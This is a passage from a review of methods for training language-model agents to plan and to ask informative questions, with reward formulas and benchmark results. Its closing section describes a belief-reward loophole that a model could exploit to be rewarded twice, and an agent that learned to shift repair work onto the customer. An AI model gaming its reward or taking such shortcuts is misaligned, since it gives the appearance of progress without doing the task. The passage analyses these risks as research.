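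When told to plan only when necessary, the models usually planned either every time or never. Reinforcement learning alone made the problem worse. The 8B model learned to plan well only after imitating 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. Paglieri and colleagues also tried penalising frequent plans and long responses during training, but the agents often stopped planning altogether.

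Both methods start with imitation. In the second stage, Paglieri and colleagues rely on the game's reward to teach the agent when to plan, while RACE labels individual turns. The two experiments' results on constant reasoning are compatible. The 70B model had no training in Crafter, whereas the agent that reasoned at every turn in Cheng and colleagues' comparison had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning, and could have learned to keep new thoughts from disrupting its plan.

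### Rewarding what the agent finds out

Neither method teaches an agent which facts to look for. For that, several groups reward each question for what it reveals. The cleanest test of the idea is ECHO, the method of Nath and colleagues. In their main game, a model has to find a secret number by asking about properties such as whether it is even. If $C_t$ is the set of numbers still possible before a question, the main part of the reward is the share that the reply rules out:

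$$r_t=\frac{|C_t|-|C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

If the answer to a question is yes for a fraction $q$ of the numbers, the question rules out a fraction $2q(1-q)$ of them on average. This is largest when $q$ is one half, so the reward favours questions that split the numbers in half, as information gain does.

ECHO compares the reward at each turn with the rewards that other attempts earned at the same turn. Ordinary training differs only in that it adds up the same rewards and gives every turn the total. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the number in 8.0% of games before training, 14.7% after ordinary training and 45.3% after ECHO. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on the game, found it in 43.1%. After ordinary training, 39% of Qwen's new questions ruled out nothing, compared with 19% after ECHO.

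Counting possibilities requires a complete list of them. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the model's own belief instead. The training program knows the answer, so after every reply it can check what probability $b_t$ the model gives it. The reward at turn $t$ is

$$r_t=r_{\text{end}}+\lambda\max\left(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\right)+r_{\text{penalty}}$$

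where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for winning, and the penalty discourages repeated questions, bad formatting and long games. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 4%, the logarithm is 1.39, and with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the question earns 0.14.

Two small Qwen3 models were trained on Twenty Questions and tested on other tasks without further training. The table shows how much higher their success rates were, in percentage points, than those of the same models trained by an ordinary method, which gives a single reward for the whole attempt.

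| Test | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, new words | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Guess My City | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder Mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 5.1 | 11.1 |

Guess My City is almost the same game as Twenty Questions, so the last two rows are better evidence of transfer. In Murder Mystery, the model investigates a crime with five suspects, and in the customer service task it must find out what is wrong with a product. The 4B model kept improving when it could ask up to 50 questions, although it had trained with only 20. But it solved only about a third of the new Twenty Questions games within the usual limit.

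Auzina and colleagues switched off the models' chain of thought to save space, so these results show that training can improve the models' questions, but not that it improves their reasoning about what to ask. By contrast, when Kriz and colleagues trained a model to ask informative questions, the training worked through the model's written reasoning.

Other methods of scoring a question differ mainly in what information they require. *CIGPO* (2026) also checks whether a piece of evidence makes the right answer more probable, but it uses a frozen copy of a model, so the measure doesn't shift as the agent learns. *InfoPO* (2026) hides a reply and calculates how much less probable the agent's next action becomes. This part of its reward doesn't require the right answer. RACE makes a similar comparison, but removes reasoning instead of a reply. Because a reply can change the next action without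 being useful, InfoPO combines this reward with one for the final result.

Zou and colleagues give each question only a rough label, positive if the reply revealed something new and negative if it didn't, and they label each update of the model's beliefs in a similar way. They use these labels to shift credit from bad turns to good ones within an attempt. With both kinds of label, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 21% to 42% on hard troubleshooting tasks and from 18% to 80% on one task of inferring a user's preferences.

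The individual scores are erratic, though. When Zou and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random on the preference task, the model scored 40%, but with 20% flipped it scored 65%. Flipping half the labels leaves them with no information, yet the model still scored 30%, well above the 18% it scored without labels. Gains of about ten points in these experiments could therefore be due to chance, but a gain of 62 points is very unlikely to be.

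### Training on many kinds of task

Varied training might teach a habit of investigating that training on a single game can't. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) tests this by training a model on all but one group of games, then testing it on the group left out. Success rates rose on every group shown, but the gain on the code-breaking game Mastermind was minimal, and the paper warns that the training might not help, or might even hurt, on other groups. *Game-TARS* (2025) similarly tested a video game agent on unfamiliar games. The agent beat human newcomers at two web games and found its way around new 3D environments, but quick play in a jumping game is weak evidence that an agent can find missing facts.

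*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, a method that rewards an agent over several tries at the same task. The agent writes a reflection on the feedback to use in later tries. Ordinary training scores each try separately, so it doesn't reward a failed first try for revealing how the task works. LaMer can reward such a try if it helps the agent do better later. LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on WebShop, and it also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. It trains agents to learn from one trial to the next, which Sawyer and colleagues found missing in Alchemy.

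### Where this training fails

The most successful rewards depend on unusually well-defined environments. In a guessing game, a program can count the numbers that are still possible, and the replies are meant to be true. Auzina and colleagues' method works without a list of possibilities, but it requires one correct answer, known in advance. A research hypothesis or a web page design has no such answer, and rewarding the model for approaching a single reference answer could make it less likely to consider others.

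A reward for information can also encourage needless questions. In Tang and colleagues' ride-planning task, a reward for each new fact would encourage the model to ask about vehicle 2's irrelevant deadline as much as vehicle 1's. Basing the reward on the model's belief in the right plan would avoid this, since learning vehicle 2's deadline should not change that belief. But this reward would still not account for the burden on the person answering, unless the designer added a penalty of the right size. Nath and colleagues warn that their agents, which trained only with simulated partners, might ask real people too many questions.

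The belief reward also has a loophole. It rewards increases in belief but doesn't penalize decreases, so a model whose belief in the right answer goes from 1% to 4%, back to 1% and up to 4% again is rewarded twice for the same progress. Counting decreases as well closed the loophole but made training less stable. The models showed no sign of exploiting it, since they asked fewer questions as training went on, and the penalty for long games discourages it. But training is sensitive to the balance between the reward and the penalty, and it collapsed when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or more.

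Rewarding only the final result can also teach an agent shortcuts. Zou and colleagues used ordinary training on a simulated telecom support task, and the agent learned to talk the customer through repairs and use its own tools less. This solved some cases, but not those where the agent had to make the repair itself.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and size affects the results. Auzina and colleagues' training made the 4B model's belief in the right answer rise faster over a game, but had no visible effect on the 1.7B model's belief. The reinforcement learning stage of RACE was less stable for smaller models on AppWorld, which had only 147 training tasks. Larger models might gain less from such training because they may already keep better track of what they have learned, but Nath and colleagues leave that question open.
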